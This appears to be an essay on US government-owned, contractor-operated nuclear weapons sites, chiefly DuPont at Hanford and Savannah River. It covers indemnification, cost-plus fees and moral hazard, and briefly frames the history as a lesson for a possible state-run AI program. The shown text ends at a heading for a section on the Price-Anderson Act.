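# Government-owned, contractor-operated weapons programs, indemnification, and what they imply for a state AI program

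## How the arrangement works and why its incentives are disputed

A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility is a plant or laboratory that the state owns and a private body, usually an industrial firm or a university, runs under contract. The United States has made most of its nuclear weapons this way since 1942. The Army owned the first sites. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took them over in 1947, and the Department of Energy (DOE) inherited them in 1977 from the AEC's short-lived successor. DuPont, General Electric, Dow Chemical, Rockwell, the University of California and others supplied the workers. The government paid the contractors' costs, added a fee, and promised to cover their liability to the public for nuclear accidents.

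The sites produced a very large arsenal and a great deal of contamination, and people have argued ever since about how far the contracts were to blame for the contamination. The argument now matters for AI too, because a government that wanted its own advanced AI program would find most of the expertise inside a few companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and might well hire them to run facilities it owned.

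### The four parts

The government owns the site, including the buildings, equipment and materials it pays for, and decides what the site is for. The contractor supplies the managers and workforce, who are not government employees. *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (National Research Council, 2013) gives a standard description of the arrangement, in which the government defines its needs, funds the work and owns the facilities, while the contractor operates them and helps find solutions. The two sides are bound by a management and operating contract, which covers the running of a whole site for years at a time, whereas most government contracts cover the delivery of a product.

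The third part of the arrangement is payment. Under cost reimbursement, or cost-plus, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs (wages, supplies and other spending that fits the contract's rules) and adds a fee, which is the contractor's profit. The parties agree on a fixed fee in advance. An award fee depends on officials' periodic ratings of the contractor's performance. An incentive fee follows a formula, such as a set amount per milestone or a share of any savings. US law forbids setting the fee as a percentage of actual costs, because the contractor would then earn more by spending more.

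Contracts often mix these, and the sums vary widely. When the University of California alone ran Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design US nuclear warheads, it earned less than $10 million a year at each. To attract industrial bidders for new contracts in the 2000s, the DOE's weapons branch raised the fees to about $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore, according to the National Research Council. At Livermore, 30 percent of the fee was fixed and 70 percent depended on performance. The $40 million was roughly 3.5 percent of what the DOE gave Livermore for science and engineering in 2010. The contractor had put up almost none of the capital, so the fee was more generous than that small percentage makes it look.

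The last part is indemnification, a promise by the government to pay damages the contractor would otherwise owe. Since 1957, its main legal basis has been the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear accidents.

Other ways of getting dangerous work done lack one or more of these parts. In a state arsenal, such as the Springfield Armory in Massachusetts, which made Army rifles until 1968, government employees do the work and nobody earns a fee. The owner of a licensed private plant, such as a commercial nuclear power station, raises its own capital, earns its revenue from sales and answers to an outside regulator that can shut it down. Under an ordinary procurement contract, a firm builds trucks or missiles, usually in its own factory. The contract may be cost-plus if the design is new, but the firm generally remains liable for its own accidents. The operator of a weapons site has no customer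 except the government. For most of the weapons complex's history, it also had no outside licensing body over it, and the agency responsible for producing the bombs judged whether the plants were safe.

### Wartime origins

The model spread in the United States during the rearmament of 1940 and 1941. The Army had six old arsenals and needed far more powder, shells and cartridges than they could make. Private firms knew how to build the plants, but few would invest their own money in factories that would be worthless in peacetime. So the government paid for dozens of new munitions plants, kept title to them, and hired companies such as DuPont, Hercules Powder and Remington Arms to run them. The Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build an atomic bomb, adopted the model in 1942 and extended it to universities.

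Davis ran reactor development at the AEC in the 1950s and was deputy secretary of energy from 1981 to 1983. His *GOCO History in DOE* gives recruitment as the first reason for using contractors. He thinks that even in wartime the project could hardly have found the managers, scientists and engineers it needed if they had had to become government employees, and that trying would have slowed everything down. Speed remained an argument for the model after the war, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island opened within a year of the first meeting at which universities discussed the idea. Supporters add that scientists on a contractor's payroll can speak more freely than civil servants. The government indemnified contractors because commercial insurers could not price a hazard nobody had met before or inspect a secret plant.

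### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they do

The standard objection to indemnification is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The phrase comes from the nineteenth-century insurance trade, and Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into modern economics in 1963. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) distinguishes insurers that can observe how careful a client is from those that cannot, a difference that matters a great deal for contractors.

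It would be easy to conclude that the cure is to make firms pay for what they break. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why this often fails. A judgment-proof firm is one that cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause. In his model a firm chooses a level of care, x, measured by what it costs. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident does harm of size L. Society does best when the firm minimises

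x + p(x)L,

which means adding care until the last dollar of it averts just one dollar of expected harm. But a firm whose assets, y, are smaller than L can lose only y. If it is neutral about risk it minimises x + p(x)y instead, and it stops adding care at the point where the last dollar still averts L/y dollars of harm. A firm with assets worth a fifth of the possible damage therefore passes up precautions that would avert two, three or four dollars of harm for every dollar spent.

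Shavell's illustration happens to be nuclear: an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a reactor that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may spend too little on safety. It may also build a reactor that nobody should have built, because most of the risk falls on other people. (Shavell treats care as effort, not cash. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, takes issue with that assumption, and it does make a difference, since cash spent on care leaves less for a court to take.)

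Liability insurance solves only part of this problem. The premium makes the utility pay for the expected harm, so it has a reason to build only when building is worthwhile. The utility also takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and price them, but if the insurer can't observe them and the law requires full coverage, the firm in the model takes no care at all. Shavell's examples of hard-to-observe precautions are operator training and the frequency of safety inspections, which are much of what keeps a nuclear plant safe. His later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005), reaches the same mixed result on compulsory insurance.

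An indemnified contractor resembles that fully insured utility, except that it pays no premium. The missing premium matters less than it might, because the state, not the contractor, decides whether a weapons plant should exist. The contractor's incentive to be careful then depends largely on whether the government can see how carefully it works. The government has some advantages over a commercial insurer, because it owns the plant, can station inspectors there and can rewrite the contract. Unlike an insurer, however, it also has a motive to overlook carelessness, because it wants the product.

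Shavell discusses other remedies for judgment-proof firms, including minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. Regulation works only as well as the regulator understands the hazard. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose. They can also deter managers at an indemnified site, because the government can pay a contractor's damages but cannot serve a manager's prison sentence.

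### What cost-plus payment does to safety

Based on liability alone, the contractor seems to have even less to lose than a judgment-proof firm, but the way it earns its money may give it different incentives.

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, asked how a government should pay a firm when it can see the firm's costs but does not know how hard the managers tried to hold them down or how easy the job was. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the technical essay accompanying Tirole's Nobel prize in economics, gives a simple version of the model. The firm announces what it expects the job to cost, and the government pays a lump sum plus a share, b, of any overrun. If b is 0, the contract has a fixed price. The firm keeps every dollar it saves, so its managers try hard, but a firm with an easy job makes a large profit at public expense.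 If b is 1, the contract is cost-plus. This eliminates the windfall but also the managers' reason to try, because the government keeps every saving. The best scheme is a menu of contracts from which the most efficient firm picks the fixed price and the others pick contracts that share their overruns with the government.

A study of French public transport by Gagnepain and Ivaldi, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites, found that pure cost-plus contracts reduced welfare because operators did too little to cut costs.

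When the government also cares about quality but cannot verify it, a fixed price rewards the firm for skimping. A cost-plus contract removes that incentive because the government pays for the quality. In later work, Laffont and Tirole found that this reasoning holds for goods whose quality buyers discover only after purchase. It does not hold for goods that buyers can inspect beforehand, because better quality then increases sales, and the government can reward the firm for its sales. The safety of a plutonium plant is an extreme case of hidden quality, since the neighbours may learn of a leak decades later or never.

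Economists have not settled how far cost pressure and safety conflict. *Regulation, Moral Hazard and Insurance of Environmental Risks* (Laffont, 1995) starts from the concern that stronger incentives to cut costs will lead a firm to take too much risk. *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly* (Hiriart and Thomas, 2015) analyses a monopoly with limited liability whose spending on prevention the regulator cannot observe, and concludes that incentives to cut costs and to invest in safety are always compatible. Both papers are pure theory about a regulated monopoly, so neither can settle what happened at a weapons site, but they do show that the claim that cost-plus contracts are safer needs evidence.

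### Rewarding the task one can measure

The fee can also lead a contractor to neglect work that it doesn't reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the example of teachers paid bonuses for their pupils' test scores. Opponents say these teachers will drill for the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing. In the paper's model, an agent divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the agent depends only on the total. A bonus for one task then draws attention away from the others, because time spent on them could have earned the bonus. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it for attention. In some cases the best contract pays a flat wage even when good measures of output are available. The argument assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus,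 which seems fair for most engineers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of equipment ownership fits the weapons sites closely. If the employer owns a machine and nobody can measure its wear, strong rewards for output will lead the operator to run it hard and skip maintenance, so the best contract rewards output only weakly. An operator that owns the machine may instead protect it too much and produce too little, so stronger rewards make sense. The government owns everything at a GOCO site, so the theory favours a flat fee, or at least one that depends little on production. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure, under strong incentives, while another does the rest on steadier pay. In a plant, that would mean a safety staff whose pay does not depend on output.

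How much real contractors respond to fees is less clear. When a committee of the National Research Council asked staff at the weapons laboratories for examples of the performance fee distorting scientific decisions, nobody gave one, even though typically a tenth or less of the fee depended specifically on the quality of science and engineering. The committee was more troubled by declining trust, with officials checking ever smaller details and the laboratories growing more averse to risk. These findings are evidence against the view that contractors simply chase fees. But part of the evidence comes from laboratory directors and senior officials, who had an interest in the answer, and it concerns research, so it may not apply to a production line with a monthly quota.

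### A worked example

This hypothetical example shows how liability, reimbursement and fees combine. Suppose an accident at a plant would do $5 billion of harm, and stopping work for a few weeks to fix a fault would cut the chance of it by one percentage point. The pause would cost $12 million in wages and upkeep while the plant makes nothing, plus $3 million in lost profit or fee. The plant should stop, because the pause would reduce expected harm by $50 million and cost society at most $15 million.

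A private owner that is liable for the harm but has only $1 billion in assets has less reason to pause. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $10 million, and the pause costs $15 million, so the owner carries on. Pausing would save it money only if it had more than $1.5 billion in assets.

If an indemnified contractor is in charge instead, the government pays the $12 million and compensates any victims. An accident would cost the contractor a $5 million fee, so a one percent chance of an accident is an expected loss of $50,000. Stopping would cost it $3 million in fees, sixty times what it would gain, so it carries on, as the private owner does. For the private owner, stopping cost one and a half times the gain. Penalties alone could change the contractor's decision only if an accident cost it more than $300 million, sixty times the $5 million fee.

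Suppose instead that the contractor keeps its fee during the pause. It then has no reason to refuse, because stopping loses it nothing. The same term would not change the private owner's decision, since pausing would still cost it $12 million for a gain of $10 million. An indemnified contractor can therefore behave better or worse than a liable firm, depending in this example on one contract term. The contractor can easily accept precautions that only cost money, but not ones that take time if its fee depends on output.

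The liability rule also affects incentives. Suppose the pause lowers the chance of an accident from two percent to one, and a court would excuse any firm that had paused. The private owner then faces an expected loss of $20 million if it carries on, but only the $15 million cost of the pause if it stops, so it stops. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule, under which only careless firms pay, gives stronger incentives than strict liability, under which a firm pays however careful it was. An indemnity that also protects negligent contractors removes that advantage.

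The government could also order the pause itself. If it will have to pay the victims, it has reason to count the full $50 million. Leaving the fee aside, ordering the pause then leaves it better off unless it values the lost weeks of output at more than $38 million. Officials in an arms race may well value them that highly. They may also not know about the fault, or expect to have left their posts before the government has to pay.

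The calculation omits other incentives. A contractor may want to protect its reputation or get its contract renewed. Its managers may fear prosecution, and its employees breathe the air in the plant and often live nearby. These concerns could outweigh $3 million, though the gap they have to close is large.

### The charge, the defence and what each predicts

Critics say the arrangement combines the worst incentives of a state with the worst incentives of a firm. A state that puts speed ahead of safety because a rival might get there first wants output quickly, and it can classify whatever would embarrass it. A government-run arsenal operates with this urgency and secrecy but earns no fee. A private plant seeks profit, but lawsuits and regulators restrain it, at least up to the value of its assets. At a GOCO site, in their view, urgency, secrecy and the pursuit of fees all favor output over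 safety, and indemnification removes the contractor's financial reason to resist.

Defenders argue that companies usually neglect safety because it is expensive. A contractor on cost-plus terms is spending the government's money, so its shareholders gain nothing from an older filter or a smaller crew. It can ask for the best equipment and the most cautious procedure, and it has a reputation to protect outside the weapons business. If the site is unsafe anyway, defenders would look first at the agency that set the quotas and the budget. But removing a firm's reason to skimp does not give it a reason to be careful, so safety also depends on the particular company's habits.

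The two accounts lead to different expectations about what the record of the sites should contain.

| | If the critics are right | If the defenders are right |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Money goes to production first, and safety work that would interrupt it waits even when funds are available | Contractors ask for ample safety spending, and shortfalls come from the agency or Congress |
| Schedule | Contractors resist stoppages, most of all where the fee depends on output | Contractors are willing to stop, and the pressure to continue comes from officials |
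| Secrecy | Contractors hide hazards from the agency as well as the public, because bad news costs them fee | Contractors report hazards to the agency, and any concealment from the public is the agency's doing |
| Penalties | Conduct improves once fines, lost fees or prosecution threaten the contractor itself | Penalties change little, or draw effort toward whatever inspectors measure |

Large cost overruns and public secrecy do not help to choose between these accounts, damning as they sound. Laffont and Tirole's model predicts overruns under any cost-plus contract, whether or not the work is safe, and a bomb factory would be secret whoever ran it. Better evidence comes from what contractors told their government overseers, and from comparing sites where the state wanted plutonium just as urgently but the contractor's pay differed. In one unusually sharp contrast, DuPont ran Hanford for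 a fee of one dollar, while later contractors elsewhere earned millions that rose and fell with the government's rating of their work.

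## DuPont at Hanford and Savannah River, 1942 to 1989

DuPont, a chemical and explosives company from Delaware, ran two of the largest sites in the weapons complex. It built Hanford, in Washington State, during the Second World War, made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb there, and left in 1946. In 1950 it agreed to build a second site at Savannah River, South, Carolina, which it ran until 1989, to make plutonium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that nuclear weapons also need. Both times the government covered DuPont's costs, took over its liability, and paid it a fee of one dollar. DuPont's record is therefore the nearest thing to a test of how a contractor behaves when it is fully protected from liability and has almost no profit at stake.

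### A reluctant contractor

In the summer of 1942 the Army hired the engineering firm Stone and Webster to build its plutonium reactors. The University of Chicago physicists who were designing the reactors thought the firm lacked the expertise for the job. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project that September, agreed and turned to DuPont.

DuPont's directors did not want the job. The company knew chemistry but had never worked with radioactivity. Critics had also called it a merchant of death for selling huge amounts of gunpowder to the Allies in the First World War. The directors also feared an accident. Walter Carpenter, the company's president, later described the conceivable losses as "just appalling—cataclysmic", in an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

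DuPont showed little eagerness for the work. After its engineers spent three days in Chicago, it suggested that the government compare plutonium with the other routes to a bomb before choosing one. It signed a preliminary contract on December 21, 1942, once Groves convinced Carpenter that the president wanted the work done.

Carpenter refused any profit or patent rights. The lawyers needed the contract to include a fee, so the parties settled on one dollar. According to Groves's memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender, and its auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term.

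The other terms were more generous. The government reimbursed all costs and losses, including a share of DuPont's general overhead. DuPont's employees kept their company salaries, which were 1.5 to 2.5 times what the government or a university paid for similar work. The government owned everything the plant produced, including the radioactive waste. DuPont could leave nine months after the war ended.

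Secrecy and the unknown size of the risk ruled out commercial insurance. Groves also worried about injuries that might take years to appear, as they had in the workers who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War. The government set up a fund for smaller claims and put it under DuPont's control, though officials had to approve each payment. At DuPont's request, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, described the arrangement in a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt initialed the letter, and DuPont kept a photostat.

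DuPont's protection was very broad. The Army, DuPont and the University of Chicago set it out in *1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943), prepared just before the final contract. DuPont would use its best judgment, but it "cannot and does not accept responsibility" for the results, or for the acts or omissions of its employees. The memorandum makes no exception for carelessness. It also describes the risk the government was taking on. If the cooling water stopped and the safety devices failed, the water left in the hottest tubes would boil within three seconds. In the worst case, the uranium would vaporize, burst the reactor apart and burn to a radioactive smoke that could kill people downwind.

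### The spare tubes

A Hanford reactor was a block of graphite about the size of a house, with aluminum tubes running through it from front to back. Workers filled the tubes with short cylinders of uranium, and river water flowed around the cylinders to cool them. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. The graphite slows these neutrons, and some go on to split more atoms. Physicists tracked the reaction with k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction grows when k is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Anything that absorbs neutrons lowers k, and filling more tubes with uranium raises it.

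The memorandum describes about 1,500 tubes in each reactor. Crawford Greenewalt, the chemical engineer who managed DuPont's side of the design, insisted on several hundred more to allow for unforeseen needs. The Chicago group objected that this caution only caused delay. Each extra tube required more holes in graphite that DuPont was machining to within five thousandths of an inch.

The disagreement was part of a larger quarrel. Eugene Wigner, who led the theoretical design at Chicago, accused DuPont of wasting months and offered to resign. He and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first experimental reactor, also thought DuPont's tolerances were too strict. Groves sent an outside scientist, Richard Tolman, to investigate. Tolman found that DuPont had already relaxed its tolerances in several places to save time, and he advised the company to look for more places to do so.

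DuPont normally took a new chemical process from the laboratory through a series of larger trial plants before building at full size. At Hanford it had to skip most of those steps and make plutonium a hundred thousand times faster than anyone had in a laboratory, so it wanted a margin in the reactor design. All three parties acknowledged in the memorandum that by-products of the reaction might "poison" a reactor by absorbing neutrons, but they did not know which by-products would do this or how badly. They also warned that radiation might make it impossible to modify a reactor once it had run, so DuPont had to put any spare tubes in at the start. Each reactor it built had 2,004 tubes, and it left about 400 of them without water fittings to save work.

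The first reactor, called B, started up on September 26, 1944. It held steady at 200 kilowatts, but when the operators raised the power to 9 megawatts, the reaction weakened and then stopped. They first suspected that boron solution, which absorbs neutrons, had leaked from a safety device, but they found no leak. An Army captain's diary lists several other possible causes, including lost helium and water seeping into the graphite, which the staff ruled out over the next few days. On September 28 the same thing happened again.

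By September 30 someone at Hanford had proposed that the reactor was producing a substance that shut it down. The timing suggested xenon-135, a gas that forms as the products of uranium fission decay. It absorbs neutrons very strongly and has a half-life of about nine hours. At 9 megawatts the reactor made enough xenon to push k below 1, so the chain reaction could not sustain itself. After the reactor stopped, the xenon slowly decayed until the reaction could start again. On October 3 the physicist Walter Zinn reported that he had produced the same effect in a research reactor near Chicago.

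Loading more uranium solved the problem. With 1,003 tubes loaded, B ran at 10 to 15 megawatts in early October. It reached 124 megawatts by the end of November, about half of the 250 it was built for. Workers spent December connecting water to the 400 unfitted tubes, and on February 4, 1945, with 2,002 tubes loaded, B reached full power. Hanford's other two reactors started with more tubes and had far less trouble. Judging by the November figure, reactors without the spare tubes would have been stuck at around half power, perhaps permanently, and the plutonium for the bomb would have arrived months later.

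### Where the caution came from

DuPont's engineers wanted the spare tubes and the Chicago physicists argued against them, probably more out of professional habit than because of the contract's terms. The engineers had seen problems emerge when chemical plants were scaled up, while the physicists trusted their calculations. Cost reimbursement made the tubes cheap for DuPont, but the physicists were also spending government money, and neither group had a profit to protect. DuPont's attention to safety was also much older than the contract. Irénée du Pont Jr., a descendant of the company's founder, told the museum that the founder built his own house a few hundred yards from his gunpowder machinery.

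The tubes are weak evidence about safety, though, because they protected output, and a stalled reactor would have been a failure for everyone under any contract. Two other episodes provide better evidence.

The government planned to put a small pilot reactor in Argonne Forest, twenty miles west of downtown Chicago. The physicist John Wheeler told DuPont that an accident there could spread lethal radiation for five miles, and Greenewalt found that 8,750 people lived within that distance. In January 1943 DuPont moved the reactor to Tennessee without consulting Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, who considered the forest site safe. The move set pilot-plant work back two months. At Hanford, DuPont's managers proposed a practice evacuation. Groves refused because a drill would have wrecked the project's secrecy, according to ACHRE, a presidential advisory committee that investigated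 Cold War radiation experiments in the 1990s. In both cases DuPont wanted more caution than the people around it, even though it was indemnified. It also still worried about lawsuits. Ten days after signing, Greenewalt noted that if Chicago ran the pilot reactor, DuPont could train its operators there and still "duck liability".

This caution had limits. Fuel fresh from a reactor contains a lot of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution is to wait before dissolving the fuel to extract the plutonium, but during the war the government wanted the plutonium quickly. ACHRE found that Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947. DuPont ran the site for most of that time.

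The neighbors heard nothing about it. In 1946 the Army arranged for Karl Herde, a DuPont biologist, to tour nearby farms posing as an Agriculture Department specialist. The two Army security agents who went with him said he had a new instrument for measuring animals' "health and vigor", but he was measuring the iodine in the animals' thyroids.

### General Electric and the Green Run

Groves and the secretary of war begged DuPont to stay on after the war, but the company wanted to keep out of the nuclear business. Carpenter used the exit clause, and DuPont was gone by September 1946. Groves had few candidates to replace it. Monsanto had run the laboratory in Tennessee, but it was short of qualified people. General Electric (GE) held out for months, then agreed on condition that the government cover all its costs and give it protection from liability much like DuPont's. GE also kept the right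 to leave if it disliked the coming atomic energy law. The company hoped to enter the nuclear business, and the government agreed to fund a laboratory in Schenectady, New York, where GE would develop nuclear power.

Officials at the new AEC soon grew impatient with GE, partly because it was building radioactive waste tanks and houses before new plutonium plants. At least at this point, the pressure to put production first came from the government. But the AEC also wanted cleaner air, and its safety advisers concluded in 1947 that wartime levels of risk were no longer justified. Hanford adopted longer cooling times and new filters, and by 1949 its daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. This happened because the agency asked for it and the rush had eased, not because fees or liability had changed.

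On the night of December 2, 1949, Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the Air Force wanted to learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. Hanford's normal emissions had become too low for practice, since aircraft lost them within two miles. So the staff dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more, and left the gas-cleaning equipment off. They recorded a release of about 7,800 curies of iodine, nearly double what they had predicted. A later study raised the estimate to 11,000.

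The weather was bad for the purpose, and the cloud hung over the area for days. In places, contamination on plants reached 400 times the level Hanford considered safe for livestock over the long term. ACHRE judged the effects on public health to be quite limited, and the release came to only about one percent of Hanford's iodine emissions in the 1940s. The public learned of the release in 1986.

Approving the Green Run and choosing the night for it were separate decisions. Representatives of the Air Force, the AEC and GE agreed to the plan at a meeting at Hanford on October 25, 1949. Jack Healy, the GE scientist who organized the monitoring, said in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of John W. Healy* (1995) that "the decision was made at the top", but he did not know by whom. He suspected that it had gone through the AEC, GE and probably the Pentagon, and said that he had heard of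 it from his manager, Herbert Parker.

Accounts of the night conflict. Healy told ACHRE that he gave the go-ahead despite the weather and felt no pressure from the Air Force. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives two versions from contractor officials who had been in charge. In one, the contractor's staff judged the weather acceptable, and in the other, the AEC wanted to wait but the Air Force overruled it. Healy's account is better supported, because he was admitting to a decision that reflected badly on him and his division had the authority to decide when Hanford could process fuel. Most likely, the government wanted the release, GE agreed to it, and a GE employee chose the time.

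GE had no plutonium quota to meet that night and no evident profit to make. It went along with a government experiment that it would not have to pay for. Parker later called the risk negligible, but he also wrote that his division would resist doing it again.

Mark Goodman, a physicist who studied these releases, found that the AEC's insurance branch had a formal role in deciding which documents to declassify. According to Goodman, the purpose was to shield the agency and its officials from legal liability, so secrecy protected more than intelligence methods. Indemnity gave the government reason to fear lawsuits, but the government could also classify the evidence. This complicates the view that indemnity simply moves that fear to a party able to act on it.

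### Savannah River

When the Truman administration decided to build a second complex in 1950, it went back to DuPont. Greenewalt, now the company's president, told shareholders that DuPont had not wanted the job and had accepted only after assurances from the highest levels that it was vital. TIME reported that year that the terms were the same as at Hanford. The magazine also noted that the Justice Department was pursuing three antitrust suits to break DuPont up even as the AEC was asking it to take on more.

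DuPont ran the Savannah River plant for 38 years, and by the usual industrial measures it did so very safely. The best defense of its record came from Forrest Remick, a nuclear engineer and vice chairman of the committee that advised the plant on reactor safety, so he was not a disinterested observer. In *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, Remick (1988) reported that one of the reactors had run for 35 years without an accident that caused anyone to miss a day of work. But lost workdays mostly result from falls, cuts and burns. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence that one isn't close.

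In the fall of 1988 a list of the 30 most significant reactor incidents at the plant became public, and the press called it a secret report. Remick disputed this. By his account, his committee had recommended that the staff study past mistakes, DuPont presented the list to the committee in 1986, and a National Academy of Sciences panel saw it later. DuPont had also sent the government reports on reactor incidents twice a year for two decades. Remick conceded that some officials in Washington did not know about the list, but said several of them were new. None of the 30 incidents had injured anyone with radiation, he wrote, and nothing in 38 years had put the plant's neighbors at risk. If he is right about the reports, DuPont was not hiding hazards from the agency, which was paying little attention to what it received.

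The events of that August support the second point. In April, the DOE had shut down the plant's P reactor to check its earthquake bracing. The shutdown was supposed to last two weeks but lasted four months. During that time, some of the reactor's large stock of newly made tritium decayed into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons. The engineer who calculated the restart settings did not allow for this. He also left out three control rods and made an error about xenon, the gas that had stopped the first Hanford reactor.

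DuPont's staff began the restart on August 7, and the reactor needed far more reactivity than they had calculated. Engineers measure reactivity in dollars and cents. Operators normally raise the power by adding a few cents, but this gap was four dollars, about one and a half times the largest on record at the plant. The missing reactivity could have suddenly returned, raising the power too fast for anyone to prevent damage. Peach (1988), testifying to Congress for the GAO in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C.*, said that a commercial plant would have had to explain the gap or shut down. Savannah River had no such rule, and the supervisor and the engineer continued the restart after a brief discussion.

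The operators took the reactor to 90 percent of its permitted power. Then xenon built up, the power fell, and they shut the reactor down early on August 9. That afternoon DuPont explained the helium-3 error to the DOE's local office, which approved another start the same day. Nobody at the office had checked the explanation, and the head of its safety branch told the GAO that his group lacked the expertise to do so. The office did not learn until August 15 that the gap was twice as large as it had thought.

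On August 10 the reactor's power drifted up by two percent or less, and an operator corrected it within seconds. Newspapers wrote of a runaway reactor. Remick, who led an inquiry into the event, compared it to a car's cruise control slipping from 50 to 51 miles an hour. The GAO agreed that neither event had endangered anyone, but it was worried that DuPont's staff had continued without knowing what was wrong and had told investigators a week later that they would do the same again. A DOE safety team recommended a shutdown, then withdrew the recommendation because its members felt "backed in a corner" by colleagues. On August 17 the local office sent DuPont a stern letter. DuPont then proposed shutting the reactor down and did so that evening.

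Peach concluded that the contractors, rather than the DOE, appeared to be in control of the DOE's plants. This deference dated back to the Manhattan Project. In an interview in the Manhattan Project Voices oral history archive, a man who followed the plutonium work at Hanford for the Army recalled that Groves told his staff to stand back and let DuPont run the job. That was sensible in 1943, because DuPont had the better engineers. But by the 1980s the commercial nuclear industry had stricter rules and better training than Savannah River. In 1981 a government task force recommended teaching the operators more reactor physics, and safety inspectors repeated the advice in 1986. DuPont's new training program was still a year away when the P reactor behaved abnormally.

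Another mishap occurred on January 22, 1989, during a pressure test on the K reactor, which was not running. A valve was in the wrong position, and the operators, who could not understand why the pressure was so low, forced in too much water. The surge damaged the cooling system and shook the building. *Du Pont Blamed for Reactor Damage* (Peterson, 1989) reported that DOE investigators who looked at the preceding week found more than two dozen operator errors, critical valves held on by nuts and bolts picked at random from shop parts, and a supervisor who approximated his figures because his calculator had no square-root key. Washington heard about the damage two days late because DuPont had not reported it at once, since nobody was hurt and the repairs would cost less than $50,000. The DOE had its own reasons to blame a contractor that was about to leave, but those reasons don't easily explain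 the findings about the bolts and the calculator.

### DuPont leaves

DuPont announced in October 1987 that it would not renew its contract. It said it no longer had any special expertise to offer, and that Washington appeared to be retreating from full liability protection, "which is critical to us". Congress had been debating bills since 1985 that would have made contractors pay for some accidents. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Wants $75 Million in Severance for 6,500 Who Aren't Losing Jobs* that DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, also complained that the work had become controversial and the atmosphere contentious.

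Days later the National Academy of Sciences published a harsh report on the government's reactors. It described Savannah River as "poorly maintained and modernized" and put most of the blame on years of lax supervision by the DOE. DuPont may well have expected the criticism, since the Academy's panel had been studying its reactors. Liability was probably one of several reasons DuPont left.

DuPont and the government then clashed over severance pay. DuPont wanted the government to pay for $75 million in severance for its 6,500 employees, about $11,500 each. The DOE said Westinghouse, the new contractor, would hire all but 37 of them on comparable terms, and the department's inspector general called the payment a windfall for people who were keeping their jobs. Heckert replied that DuPont's policy had long promised a week's pay for each year of service, even to staff who moved straight to a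 similar job, and that the 1950 contract obliged the government to pay all costs. When the energy secretary suggested that DuPont pay the $75 million itself, as a fair price for escaping the plant's risks, Heckert called the idea "totally unacceptable".

A contractor with a one-dollar fee could still have a lot of money at stake, because under cost reimbursement the government paid for the company's own personnel policies, from wartime salaries to severance. This gave DuPont no reason to skimp on safety or hurry production. But anyone who proposes a nominal fee to remove the contractor's financial interest should also look at who decides what counts as a cost.

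### What the one-dollar fee explains

DuPont's fee never changed, so it can't explain why the company's conduct did. In 1943 DuPont moved a reactor away from a city, although doing so took extra time. In 1988 its staff at Savannah River kept raising the power of a reactor they did not understand. Long success is a more likely cause of the change, and even Remick conceded "some admitted complacency" after thirty years without a serious accident. Savannah River also had no outside regulator, and the government, which owned the plant, could not check DuPont's calculations.

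In the previous section's worked example, a contractor that keeps its fee during a pause has no reason to refuse one. DuPont was in that position in August 1988 and still did not pause. Its staff never weighed the delay against the danger because they did not see any danger. Taking production out of the fee makes a contractor more willing to stop, but that helps only if someone notices that it should. DuPont does seem to have been willing. When the DOE finally put its objections in writing, DuPont offered to shut down within hours, whereas a contractor that stood to lose millions of dollars if the month's output fell might have argued.

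The record is less informative about the effects of indemnity, because DuPont always had it and there is no period without it for comparison. It does show that large firms value the protection. DuPont would not start without it, GE asked for the same, and DuPont cited its erosion as a reason for leaving. This is a problem for anyone who wants contractors to bear their own liability. Shavell's model implies that liability works best on firms with enough assets to pay damages, but those firms also have the most to lose by taking the job. If they all decline, the government is left with companies that have too few assets for liability to deter them.

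How serious that problem is depends on how many firms can do the work. In 1942 Groves could find only one firm he trusted to build Hanford, so DuPont could set its own terms. By 1989 DuPont itself said its expertise was no longer unique. When it left Savannah River that spring, Westinghouse took over the plant and nearly all of its staff.

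## The Price-Anderson Act and the dispute over negligent contractors

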